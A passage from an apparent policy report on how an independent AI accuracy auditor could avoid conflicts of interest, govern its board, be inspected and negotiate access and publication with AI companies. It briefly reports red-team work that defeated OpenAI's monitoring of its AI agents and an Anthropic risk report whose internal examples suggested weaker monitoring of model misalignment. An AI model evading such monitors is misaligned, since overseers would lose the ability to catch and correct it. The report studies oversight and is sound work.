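| Shares and options | None for staff, board members or their partners, except through broad investment funds |
| Past employment | For 36 months after leaving a tested company, nobody may write reference answers, grade or settle disagreements |
| Consultancy, fees and travel | None while in post, whatever the sum, and none in the previous 36 months for anyone who decides marks |
| Later jobs | Staff must report job talks at once, lose access to held-out questions, and wait 12 months before joining a tested company |
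| Advice sold by the auditor | None |

Kalkar and colleagues would bar evaluators from assessing a company if they or their immediate family directly own its shares. That rule may be enough for an evaluator who examines one company, but not for an auditor who ranks ten companies. An auditor who owns shares in one chatbot's maker would gain if a rival's chatbot did badly, so letting that auditor grade only the rivals would not remove the conflict. An exception for broad funds is necessary because most pension funds own shares in large technology companies.

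The rule on past employment hinders an accuracy auditor less than it would hinder a body that tests for dangerous capabilities, because graders need to understand drug doses, tax or election law more than they need to have trained a model. A former AI engineer could still advise on how a product's search tool works, without seeing the questions or marks.

The ban on selling advice follows the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which stops financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. An auditor that charged a company for help fixing errors would have a reason to find errors it could fix and to praise the product afterwards.

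Cochrane's periods cover only past jobs, but the hope of a new job can influence people at least as much. Between 2015 and 2017, the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that its regulator, the PCAOB, planned to inspect. The lists came from a PCAOB official who had moved to KPMG and from others who wanted jobs there. KPMG staff then reworked some of the files before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 the firm paid $50 million to settle charges over this and cheating in internal exams. An auditor's held-out test questions would be just as useful to an AI company as those lists were to KPMG.

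A waiting period before staff can join an AI company is only fair if the auditor pays them during it. If two people a year left for AI companies and each received 12 months' salary at the sample budget's average of $140,000, the cost would be $280,000, or 8% of running costs. The waiting period may also be unenforceable in California, where many AI companies are based and the law voids most agreements that stop people from changing jobs. Even without a waiting period, the auditor could publish a list of former staff who have joined tested companies and recheck a sample of the marks they gave in their last year.

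The auditor should also check declarations against an outside source. American researchers can compare doctors' statements with payment records because the law requires drug companies to report what they pay doctors. No similar register covers AI companies, so the auditor should ask every company it tests for a yearly list of payments to anyone on the auditor's staff or board. Someone who wanted to hide a payment would then need the company to leave it off the list.

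### Do evaluators think like the people they evaluate?

Financial rules do not address the beliefs that evaluators share with the staff of AI companies. Kalkar and colleagues cite researchers who see "much cultural or social entanglement" between AI evaluators and staff at leading AI companies. The two groups often have the same friends, professional networks and ideas about which risks matter. The auditing institute AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, according to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). This removes a financial pressure but does not change where evaluators trained or whom they know.

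The charge is less serious for factual reliability than for predictions about dangerous AI, because checking a tax allowance doesn't require a theory of AI risk. But the staff's outlook can still affect which subjects they test, which errors they count as serious and which claims they treat as settled. A team of young software engineers, for example, might write many questions about programming and very few about care homes.

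A mixed panel is the usual remedy. Kalkar and colleagues want teams to include people who know the setting in which a product is used, and cite a proposal to have disabled people help test whether AI tools are accessible. An accuracy auditor could similarly include pharmacists, benefits advisers, librarians and speakers of minority languages. They would notice missing topics, and their mistakes would differ enough to partly cancel out.

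A majority vote does not correct mistakes that all the graders share. Suppose each grader misses 20% of errors, and half of those are missed by everyone because they all hold the same false belief. If the other misses are independent, a majority vote of three graders misses about 13% of errors, and a vote of a hundred still misses 10%. Adding graders can reduce that 10% only if some of them do not hold the belief.

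*How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI*, by Forum AI, a company that supplies such experts, warns against balancing panels by counting members from each side. It prefers independent thinkers who can understand both sides, and argues that well-known experts are harder to pressure because their reputations are at stake. Three loyal supporters from each party would make a poor panel. But famous experts also have published opinions to defend, and whoever picks the panel can call people who agree with them "independent thinkers".

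The auditor can test graders for bias instead of guessing at it from their backgrounds. It can plant pairs of invented answers that contain the same kind of error, one flattering to the left and one to the right. If graders catch many more of the errors that flatter one side, their grading is biased, even if the panel is politically balanced. The same method works for answers that praise or criticise AI companies.

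### Appointing and removing the board

The board should hire the head of the audit body, approve the budget and enforce the conflict-of-interest rules, but it should not see findings before publication or change them. Otherwise, anyone who wanted a better result for a product would only need to persuade a few board members.

A workable board might have nine members. A national academy of sciences, a federation of consumer groups and a judicial appointments body would each choose three, and AI companies and ministers would choose none. Each member would serve a single six-year term, because someone who hopes for a second term has a reason to please whoever grants it. Every two years, each appointing body would replace one of its three members. A government that gained control of two of the appointing bodies could then fill only two seats per round, so it wouldn't control a majority until the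 third round, four years after the first.

Long terms and slow replacement also protect bad members, so the rules need a way to remove someone, but only for listed reasons such as hiding a conflict of interest, leaking questions or persistent absence. Publishing an unpopular opinion should not be one of them. An outside lawyer should establish the facts, the accused member should have a chance to reply, and removal should require the votes of two thirds of the other members.

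### The expulsion of Peter Gøtzsche

Cochrane used a lower threshold in September 2018, when its Governing Board voted to expel one of its own members from the organisation. He was Peter Gøtzsche, a Danish physician who had helped to found Cochrane and ran its Nordic centre. Six members voted for expulsion, five voted against and one abstained. Four members then resigned in protest and two more stepped down to keep the balance between elected and appointed members, so the board lost seven of its 13 members, including Gøtzsche.

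Gøtzsche said Cochrane was punishing dissent. He had recently co-written a critique of its review of human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccines, and he accused its leaders of becoming too commercial and too close to industry. The board replied that it had based its decision on complaints about his behaviour over many years, not on his scientific views. The complaints included his use of Cochrane's letterhead in ways that could make his own opinions look like Cochrane's. An outside lawyer had reviewed complaints before the vote.

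In November 2018, Tovey and colleagues denied that Cochrane planned to weaken its rules on industry money or work more closely with industry. The rules became stricter in 2020, which supports Cochrane on that point. But Cochrane's audit had found uneven enforcement, which gave critics some reason for concern. These facts don't show whether the board would have expelled someone who behaved in the same way but agreed with its leaders.

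Gøtzsche continued the dispute in *Requiem for the Cochrane Collaboration*, published by the Brownstone Institute, a think tank known for opposing COVID-19 restrictions. He accuses Cochrane of blocking an update of his breast cancer screening review for political reasons. He reports that 11 people sent 91 comments covering 21 pages, and calls the process absurd and excessive. So many comments could be a sign of obstruction or of ordinary care with a disputed subject. Telling which would require comparing them with the comments on a similar update by less controversial authors.

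The board's main difficulty was judging one of its own critics. A vote of six to five could not persuade outsiders that the complaints were justified, even if they all were. A two-thirds rule would have required eight of the 12 votes and kept Gøtzsche on the board. That might have prolonged a real problem with his conduct, so the board would also have needed milder penalties, such as a public reprimand or a ban on using its letterhead.

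### How fact-checking networks assess their members

An auditor's own board cannot be the only body that checks its work. Fact-checking networks offer a model of outside assessment, and the EFCSN describes its procedure in detail:

1. Two outside assessors compare the applicant with each part of the code. Neither knows who the other is. They must have no conflict of interest and cannot work for a member of the network.
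2. The network asks members from the applicant's country or region for their opinions.
3. The network's Governance Body votes. Approval takes two thirds of the votes, and more than half of the body's members must take part. They must seek the assessors' opinions but need not follow them, and they must explain the decision.
4. A rejected applicant can appeal within a month. Two new assessors examine the case, but the same Governance Body decides. If the appeal fails, the applicant must wait 12 months to try again.
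5. Membership expires after 24 months, and the member then goes through the same assessment again.

EFCSN's *CivilNet* (2025), the published record for an Armenian news outlet, shows how this works. One assessor raised no objections. The other asked for more information on three points, including how readers could get an independent review of a complaint. CivilNet answered, and both assessors rated it compliant. If the first assessor had worked alone, CivilNet might not have been asked for more information. The record is dated 27 weeks after the application, although the network aims to finish within 90 working days (18 weeks). The answers about income sources are confidential.

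For a country with few applicants, the code provides three assessors, A, B and C, who work in the order AB, AC, BC. Any two pairs drawn from three people have someone in common, so one assessor always judges the same organisation twice in a row, which makes the rotation weaker than it sounds. An auditor that wanted two new people each time would need at least four assessors.

Anyone can complain to the network about a serious breach if the member has not resolved the matter. The Governance Body hears the member, gets an outside assessor's opinion and must decide within 60 working days. The penalties are a private reprimand, a public one, loss of voting rights, suspension for up to three years, or expulsion with a ban on reapplying for three to five years. The network publishes outcomes in an annual report due by the end of the following June, so the public may learn about a January decision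 nearly 18 months later.

The IFCN's procedure is similar but has usually relied on one outside assessor, whose report goes to an advisory board for a vote. The IFCN began with yearly renewals, which catch problems sooner but leave less time for each assessment. Its host, Poynter, also owns PolitiFact, one of the organisations the IFCN assesses. Admission can be worth a lot of money, because Meta chooses its fact-checking partners from the networks' members. CivilNet joined the IFCN in 2023 and began working with Meta the following year.

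### Can members police each other?

Critics object that fact-checkers write and enforce their own code. More than 40 of them drafted and approved the EFCSN's code, and major changes need the support of three quarters of the members. There is a good case for letting fact-checkers regulate each other, because they know what careful work looks like and a scandal at one member damages them all. Governance Body members also cannot take part in assessments of their own organisations.

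However, the two-thirds rule that helps keep out doubtful applicants also makes it harder to penalize existing members. If nine people vote, four can block either an admission or a penalty. The 24-month limit partly corrects this, because a member that escaped a penalty will need two thirds of the votes to stay in.

Self-government works least well when all the members have the same interest. The code lets members take money from online platforms if they disclose it. Many fact-checkers depended on Meta when they wrote the code, so they were unlikely to ban its money. For the same reason, an accuracy auditor should not let AI companies vote on its rules. It could use experienced fact-checkers as assessors if someone else appoints them.

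The EFCSN also admits that neither its assessors nor its Governance Body has the power to verify what members declare about their ownership and funding. It can punish a false statement only after someone else exposes it.

### Accreditation and proficiency tests

Accreditation goes further, because assessors visit the organisation, question staff and watch them work. Different standards apply to different jobs:

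- ISO/IEC 17025 is for laboratories that test or calibrate things.
- ISO/IEC 17020 is for inspection bodies, which often rely on professional judgement.
- ISO/IEC 17043 is for organisations that run proficiency tests.
- ISO/IEC 42006 is for bodies that certify how companies manage AI.

ISO/IEC 17025 fits an accuracy auditor best because the auditor's main job is testing. The auditor could seek accreditation for one defined task, such as grading English answers about medicines against a key. Kalkar and colleagues want approval to cover only named kinds of work, so that a body approved to assess AI tutors would not automatically be approved to assess cyber capabilities. They also note that the criteria and institutions for accrediting or certifying AI evaluators do not yet exist, so a new auditor would have to help an accreditation body develop them.

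A proficiency test checks results instead of procedures. It works like the auditor's own checks on its graders, except that an outside provider supplies the answers with known errors. Kalkar and colleagues suggest hiding such tests in ordinary work, as some forensic laboratories do, because people try harder when they know they are being tested. Suppose graders catch 95 of 100 errors in an announced test but only 80 of 100 in a hidden one. Chance would rarely produce such a gap, and the auditor should use the lower figure when correcting error rates.

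The auditor's engineers would have to let the provider insert fake answers into the grading system and remove them before calculating results. Only two or three people should know which answers are fake, and none of them should grade. The provider should also write answers in each product's usual style, or experienced graders will soon recognise them.

### Inspections, and what paper checks miss

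The PCAOB inspects accounting firms every year if they audit more than 100 listed companies, and at least every three years if they audit fewer. Inspectors choose some audits at random and others because they look risky, then examine parts of the files. In 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, and 39% in 2024, the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The companies' accounts may still have been right, and the rate for all audits may be lower because inspectors look for risky ones. But these firms had qualified staff, written procedures and internal reviews, and many of their audits still fell short.

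Kalkar and colleagues propose similar checks for AI evaluators, covering random cases, important ones and those that drew credible complaints. Serious failures would stop an evaluator from taking new work. If there were only one accuracy auditor, that penalty would also leave the public without findings, so it would be better for another organisation to re-mark the disputed round while the auditor continued under supervision.

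The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) shows why inspectors need to examine the work itself. It sold breast implants with a European safety mark while filling many of them with cheap industrial silicone not approved for medical use. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland, which had approved PIP's quality system, visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2006. It always gave notice, and PIP hid the evidence before visits. TÜV Rheinland did not test implants or look at business records, which could have shown what silicone PIP was buying. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons had reported unusual numbers of ruptures. By then hundreds of thousands of women had the company's implants.

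TÜV Rheinland said that PIP had deceived it too. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, though they had to act if they saw signs of a problem. The EU has since required certifiers of medical devices to make unannounced visits.

An accuracy auditor could deceive its inspectors in much the same way. Suppose its protocol requires two independent graders, but staff are behind schedule and the second grader copies most of the first one's marks. The forms would be complete and the reported agreement high, so an inspector who read only the protocol and the forms would approve. Arriving without notice, checking when each mark was entered and having outsiders re-mark 200 saved answers would probably reveal the copying.

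A new auditor without the resources for every control should start with hidden tests and surprise re-marking, because these check the marks used to calculate its error rates.

| Control | Failure it detects | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Matching declarations from staff and AI companies | Hidden payments and shares | Both sides conceal the tie |
| Public list of former staff at tested companies | Leniency before a job move | Too few moves to show a pattern |
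| Planted pairs of answers with opposite slants | Political or commercial bias in grading | Graders recognise the pairs |
| Review of topics by people from other fields | Neglected subjects and users | One person chooses all the reviewers |
| Hidden proficiency tests | Careless or poorly trained graders | Planted errors that are too easy |
| Surprise re-marking of saved answers | Copied, invented or skipped marks | A leak of which answers inspectors will check |
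| Accreditation | Missing skills, records or procedures | Competent use of a poor method |
| Two new outside assessors each time | Leniency towards familiar people | A small pool of experts who all know each other |
| Outside fact-finding before removing a board member | Punishment of dissent | The board chooses a friendly investigator |

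## What AI evaluation institutes do about access, money and publication

AI evaluation institutes already negotiate with the companies that an accuracy auditor would test. Some institutes see far more than the public does, but in return they often let a company remove information from their reports. An accuracy auditor needs such agreements less often, because anyone can use the products it tests.

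### Who pays the institutes

| Institute | Payer | Access | Who controls publication | Tests factual accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | British government | Public models, and some before release | AISI, for studies such as its experiment on voters | Occasionally |
| METR | Donors, including AISI, and a contract with the European AI Office | From public models to employee-like access | METR, but companies can often require redactions | No |
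| Epoch AI | Mainly donors, with some contracts from AI companies and governments | Mainly public models | Epoch AI, unless a contract restricts it | Mathematics and work tasks, not everyday facts |
| AVERI | Donors, but no cash from frontier AI companies or their executives | None, because it performs no audits | AVERI | No |

CAISI, the American counterpart of AISI, has also tested models before release. Britain and the United States both belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which has ten members and has published best practices for outside evaluators. Apollo Research, based in London, tests models for deceptive behaviour.

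Other bodies have closer commercial ties to the industry. MLCommons, which publishes benchmarks, is a consortium whose members include AI developers. Artificial Analysis sells its data to businesses. In November 2025 it released AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 factual questions with scoring that penalises wrong answers but not abstentions. The test is close to an accuracy auditor's work, but it covers models without web search rather than the products people use. LMArena ranks models by asking visitors to its website which of two anonymous answers they prefer, and visitors may well prefer a confident false answer to a hesitant true one.

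Donors have plenty of money for AI evaluation. METR's *Updates* reports about $71 million in commitments over six months in 2026, enough to run the sample accuracy auditor for 15 years at $4.6 million a year. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Coefficient Giving has granted Epoch AI at least $34.6 million in total since March 2025, so Epoch AI would be badly hurt if this one donor changed its priorities.

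METR has taken no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. But it uses a significant number of free tokens, the units of text that developers charge for. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given METR access and tokens. A company that withdrew them could make METR's research more expensive or stop part of it.

An accuracy auditor does not need to take this risk. The sample auditor collects 92,000 answers a year. Even at ten cents each, it would pay only $9,200, less than 0.3% of its running costs.

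### OpenAI and FrontierMath

In November 2024 Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. It first disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the work on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems. OpenAI owned the problems and could see most of them and their solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role.

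Epoch AI said that its contract had prevented it from disclosing OpenAI's funding earlier, and admitted that it should have negotiated harder. It also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, and that it was preparing a separate set that OpenAI could not see. Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke the agreement, but outsiders had to trust that it hadn't, and for six weeks they did not know about the funding.

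Epoch AI now lists its partnership with OpenAI on its website. This disclosure came too late for the mathematicians, who had to decide whether to contribute before the benchmark existed. An accuracy auditor should therefore publish every funding contract before the work starts and tell question writers who is paying when it asks them to contribute. No company should own the questions or see the answer key, even if it promises not to train on them.

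### Two ways to reach a product

A consumer tester who buys a washing machine in a shop gets the same machine as other customers. If the manufacturer supplied it, the manufacturer could pick an unusually good one. An accuracy auditor can similarly open ordinary accounts with a chatbot, or it can ask the developer for special access and records. The two routes answer different questions:

| Question | As a customer | With the developer's cooperation |
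|---|---|---|
| How often does the public product give wrong answers? | Yes | Only if the developer supplies the same product |
| Do answers change with a user's history? | For accounts that the auditor creates | For real users, from the developer's logs |
| Exactly when did the product change? | Roughly, and only if the change is large | Yes, from version records |
| Did the company know about an error before the auditor reported it? | No | Yes, from complaints and internal tests |
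| Why did the product make the error? | Sometimes, from its links | More often, from its instructions and search results |
| How accurate will the next version be? | No | Yes, if the auditor can test it before release |

The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* recommends accessing a system the way its end users do, and gives an API as an example. The API example suits software that a business has built on the API, but not a public chatbot.

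*Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* reports that outside auditors typically get only public APIs and rarely see training data, code or documentation. Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification organisations, points out in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that the amount of access an evaluator has shapes its whole method.

The developer may not hold all the useful records. Kalkar and colleagues note that information about how a product performs in real use often belongs to the organisation that deploys it, and that often nobody collects it. An auditor checking whether a council's chatbot misinforms people about housing benefit might need the developer's version records, the complaints the council has received and a caseworker who can recognise a wrong answer.

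### Does an accuracy audit need inside access?

Safety auditors have good reason to want inside access, because a model may be dangerous before its release, and a company may use it internally without ever selling it. Brundage and colleagues therefore argue that auditors should look at internal use, information security and how a company makes safety decisions. But a false statement to the public does its harm in an answer that a customer can see, which suggests that an accuracy auditor needs much less access. Three possible objections are that companies may give auditors special test versions, personalise answers for each user, and update their systems without announcing it.

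A company that recognised an auditor's account could give it a better version of its product than other users get. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, using software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution while the test lasted.

In April 2025, Meta submitted a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, tuned for conversation, to LMArena. It ranked second, but the version Meta released to the public was later ranked about 30 places lower. The same month, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a paper by researchers from the AI company Cohere, several universities and other institutions, found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on LMArena before releasing Llama 4. Developers could choose which results to make public. Cohere competes in the same ranking, but other people can check the number of versions.

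LMArena replied that any developer could test several versions, that this helped developers find the one people preferred, and that the paper contained factual errors. Testing to choose a better product is legitimate, but a company that publishes only its best result can also gain from luck, as it would if it hired several auditors and published only the best audit. If it tested 27 equally good versions of a chatbot, each wrong 15% of the time, with a standard error of one percentage point per test, the lowest measured error rate would average about 13%. The auditor can remove this advantage by testing the released version again with new questions and publishing only the second result.

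The auditor can check for special treatment by asking the same questions through accounts the company knows about and accounts it doesn't. Suppose the known accounts get wrong answers 12% of the time and the unknown accounts 16%. With 2,300 independent answers from each group, a gap that large would hardly ever occur by chance. Inside access is a poor substitute for this check, because a company that wanted to cheat could also show the auditor misleading records.

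Some chatbots use earlier conversations to personalise their answers. Suppose 30% of users have enough history to affect their answers, and the error rate is 25% for them but 15% for everyone else. The overall error rate is 0.7 × 15% + 0.3 × 25% = 18%, but an auditor that uses only new accounts will report 15%.

The auditor can build accounts with different histories, such as one that has often asked about alternative medicine, and test whether the history leads to worse answers. But it can't find out from outside how many real users have similar histories. It could ask the developer for anonymous totals or recruit volunteers to share their chats. Until it has either, it should state that the main error rate applies to new accounts.

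Suppose an unannounced update raises a chatbot's error rate from 15% to 20%. An auditor that asks 50 new questions a day would need about 900 answers (18 days of testing) before the update and another 900 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. A dated list of updates from the developer would let the auditor start a new test the morning after each one.

Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically when an assumption behind them no longer holds. A list of updates from the company would make this rule much easier to apply, and it would reveal little of commercial value if it gave only dates and the parts of the product that changed. But the auditor should keep asking its daily questions, since a company could leave an embarrassing update off the list.

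The argument for less access therefore holds for measuring the main error rate. An accuracy auditor needs the developer's help mainly to learn who is affected by an error, when it began and what the developer knew. The auditor should ask for those few records and collect the AI system's answers itself.

### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how much a company's records can change an outsider's judgement. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing their own goals. The reviewers read Anthropic's internal report but had no wider access to the company.

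Jurkovic and colleagues thought that Anthropic was probably right, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do so much harm. But the internal report contained examples, omitted from the public version, that led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the public report could have agreed with its conclusion but trusted the safeguards too much.

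In an accuracy audit, a company could likewise publish a correct error rate but leave out its internal list of the worst errors. An auditor that sees the list should be free to report that it changed the auditor's opinion, even if some entries must stay confidential.

METR worked under different terms on three occasions in 2026. The first was a pilot with four companies, which METR described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The last was its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which looked at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

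| METR's work | The company's rights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Redact the report, or withdraw partway without any public notice | No important redactions except those that the report points out |
| October review | Veto the review or redact any part of it | No redactions |
| November assessment | Redact non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative |

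Anthropic had the strongest rights in October, including a veto, and did not use them, although nobody can tell whether the possibility of a veto made the reviewers more cautious. In November it had no veto, but it had shown METR far more and so had more confidential information to protect. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

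For the November assessment, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know what they are missing. METR still reached a conclusion that was awkward for Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

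The pilot's right of "silent exit" is more troubling, because a company could have joined, seen that the work was going badly and left without readers ever knowing. If ten companies join a similar accuracy test and the three with the worst results leave, the published average covers only the best seven.

In May 2026 METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a small staff survey and for counting a missing response as a negative one. Anthropic planned to change the report, so METR published one review of the original and another of the expected new version, and recommended the first to readers. This is a useful precedent because, without the first review, people who read the corrected report might not have known about the mistake.

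In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) objects more generally to relying on evaluators' private judgement. There are no settled methods for measuring the risk that humans lose control of AI, so Cotra thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" or "auditing" safety. If outsiders can't see the evidence, they can't use it to develop better standards.

Factual accuracy is easier to measure, which weakens the first part of this objection, but an accuracy auditor also has little to keep secret apart from its held-out questions. A blog post by Canada's safety institute, summarised by the AI Security Institute, recommends being open about aims and methods but withholding details that could help people build weapons or break a model's safeguards. A chatbot's wrong answer about a tax allowance poses no such danger.

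### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators in their offices, with access similar to employees'. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

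Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasised that Anthropic could not veto the six evaluators' conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) emphasised that the company could require them to redact some sensitive findings. Both press reports were correct. METR could publish its conclusions, but Anthropic could remove some of the reasons for them, as the November assessment soon confirmed.

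Kalkar and colleagues think these tensions over publication threaten the evaluators' independence. They also worry that embedding lets developers decide which questions evaluators ask and what counts as good evidence. METR's team used equipment and workspace that Anthropic supplied. This is convenient and reduces the risk of leaks, but Anthropic can end the arrangement by taking back the laptops.

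Embedding evaluators in AI companies has produced findings that a customer could never obtain, because the tests had to be run from inside. In October 2026, according to METR's list of updates, a METR employee and an employee of the nonprofit Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had earlier done the same at Anthropic.

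An accuracy auditor has much less reason to station staff inside an AI company. It could send its own staff for a few days to check version records or complaints, and leave the testing to colleagues who have never met the developers. This would also limit the confidential information it has to protect. METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public systems. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. A worse attack would expose less if the auditor held fewer confidential files.

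The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' trade group, sees outside testing as something for companies to use when they find it helpful. It describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm safety claims or add expertise "in appropriate contexts" (Frontier Model Forum, 2025). If companies decide which contexts are appropriate, they can decline any assessment they expect to go badly. This is another reason for the auditor to choose a main test that it can run without a company's invitation.

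### AVERI's assurance levels and AEF-1

AVERI, whose founders include former OpenAI staff, aims to improve audits that other organisations will perform. It sells no audits, so it has no commercial reason to recommend unnecessary ones, but it has to rely on other organisations' audits to learn whether its advice works.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how far readers can trust an audit's conclusions:

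- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. The auditor still relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly judge particular systems. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a minimum for frontier AI.
- **AAL-2** requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the company. It is their near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
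- **AAL-3** would take still less on trust and examine more of the company, but it is not yet technically or organisationally possible.
- **AAL-4** is also not yet possible. The auditor would be able to rule out any deception by the company that was serious enough to matter.

After reviewing an earlier Anthropic report in 2025, METR acknowledged that its methods would not hold up if a developer tried to game the review.

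The levels do not suit an accuracy auditor well. They rise with access to non-public information, but an anonymous test of a public chatbot can rule out some deception because the company is not involved. A visit to the company's offices might lead to a higher level but a less reliable error rate.

The auditor can still borrow the idea of telling readers how much to trust each statement. It could mark every finding as "tested by us", "checked against company records" or "stated by the company". An error rate the auditor measured through anonymous accounts would be marked "tested by us". A claim that the company fixed an error on 3 March might start as "stated by the company" and change to "checked against company records" once the auditor had seen the version records.

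AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, sets minimum conditions for evaluators' independence, access and openness. A small auditor negotiating with a very large company could cite such a standard instead of arguing for each condition separately. But evaluators wrote it, so the auditor's critics may want someone else to decide whether it goes far enough. Meeting the standard also doesn't show that an evaluator's questions were good or that its answer key was correct.

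### When a company withholds evidence

Companies sometimes refuse an auditor's requests, or agree so late that the records are useless. Kalkar and colleagues describe a case in Michigan, where the state's unemployment agency used an algorithm from an outside supplier, FAST Enterprises. The agency depended on the supplier for data and failed to give the state's auditor general credible, complete and timely records. An accuracy auditor could have the same trouble with a hospital or council that bought its chatbot from a supplier.

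Kalkar and colleagues propose a procedure for such disputes:

1. Before testing, the evaluator lists the records it needs and explains why.
2. The body that oversees evaluators checks that the request is proportionate to the question and the risk.
3. A company that objects must propose an alternative.
4. If the two sides still disagree, an independent arbitration authority makes a final and binding decision.
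5. The evaluator reports any remaining gap and how it affected the conclusions.

The EU's Digital Services Act, which gives researchers access to data from very large online platforms, has a similar system. Researchers must show that their requests are necessary and proportionate, and platforms can suggest other data that would serve the same purpose. In an AI audit, a chatbot company might refuse to hand over complaints that contain users' names but offer copies with the names removed. An arbitrator could accept this if the auditor only wanted to know when people first reported an error.

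No arbitration authority of this kind yet exists for AI. Until one does, the auditor and the company can name an arbitrator in their contract and give that person ten working days to decide. Testing of the public product should continue in the meantime, so that a company can't use an objection to delay the whole report.

The final step depends on treating "insufficient evidence" as a proper result. Suppose the auditor asks two companies how long they took to fix reported errors. One took a week and shares its records, while the other took six months and refuses. If the auditor simply leaves out the second company, it has rewarded the refusal. It should instead publish something like this:

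> We could not determine how quickly Company B corrects reported errors. We asked for its correction records on 1 March 2027. The company refused on 12 March and offered no alternative. The arbitrator ruled on 26 March that our request was proportionate.

The auditor could abuse this power by demanding records it doesn't need and then criticising the company for refusing, so someone else should judge the request. The auditor should also distinguish missing records from a test that was too small, which is not the company's fault.

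### Contract terms to refuse

An auditor can reasonably agree to protect trade secrets, give a company notice before publication and correct proven mistakes. It should refuse the following terms:

| Term | Why it is harmful | What to offer instead |
|---|---|---|
| The company may veto publication | It can suppress any bad result | The right of reply that other companies get |
| The company may redact any non-public information | It can remove the evidence for a finding | Redactions only for listed reasons, each marked in the report, with an arbitrator for disputes |
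| The auditor may not mention redactions | Readers cannot tell what is missing | A public list of redactions and the findings that depend on them |
| The company may withdraw without notice | Only good results come out | A list of participants before testing, and a note if one leaves |
| The contract or its funding is secret | Readers and contributors cannot see conflicts of interest | Publication of the contract before work starts |
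| The company owns the questions or sees the answer key | It can train on them | Supervised inspection of disputed questions, which the auditor then retires |
| The auditor tests only a version that the company supplies | The public may get a worse one | A separate test of that version, outside the main error rate |
| The company may choose which test results to publish | It can benefit from lucky results | Publication of every test in the round |
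| The auditor may not test the public product without permission | The company can end the audit by ending the contract | A clause that preserves the right to test as a customer |
| The company supplies free accounts or tokens | It can identify the auditor and cut off its supply | Payment at the normal public price |
| The auditor must report within a few days | It has no time to check its marks | A timetable fixed in the protocol |

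The ban on testing without permission is the worst of these terms for an accuracy auditor, because it stops the auditor from refusing the other terms and testing anyway. Without the ban, an auditor that fails to reach an agreement can still open an account, ask its questions and publish the error rate. METR, by contrast, could not have studied Anthropic's internal research without Anthropic's consent, so it had to accept some redactions or give up the work.

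## Withstanding political and legal pressure

Fact-checkers have been subpoenaed, sued, and called censors by politicians. An accuracy auditor can refuse a bad contract with an AI company, but it can't opt out of these pressures.

### How common the pressure is

The International Fact-Checking Network asked its members about pressure in 2025, and 137 organisations answered. Of these, 65% reported harassment or threats, 29.2% reported pressure, restrictions or interference from government authorities, and 20.4% faced legal action over their journalism. The share reporting harassment was down from 78% in 2024, but 24.1% of organisations said it had become more frequent. Of those harassed, 17.1% changed how they worked, for example by altering bylines or pausing coverage.

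The network had not asked about government pressure before, so the survey cannot show whether it is growing. The survey also does not measure severity, so an angry call from a ministry and a police raid might both count. The rise in lawsuits since 2024 amounts to only five or six organisations, and the survey does not report who sued or who won. About 45 of the network's roughly 182 members did not answer the question about governments, so the share of all members that had faced such pressure could be anywhere from 22%, if none of those 45 had, to 47%, if all of them had.

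Successful pressure may not appear in the figures, because an organisation that drops a subject to avoid trouble may have no trouble to report. The share of the network's members covering climate science fell from 75.2% to 55.5% in a year, and coverage of every other listed subject also fell. The network could not tell whether members had run short of money or had chosen to narrow their work. An auditor can show where it has cut back by publishing the number of questions on each subject in every round and explaining any large cut.

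### Lawsuits, visas and published accounts

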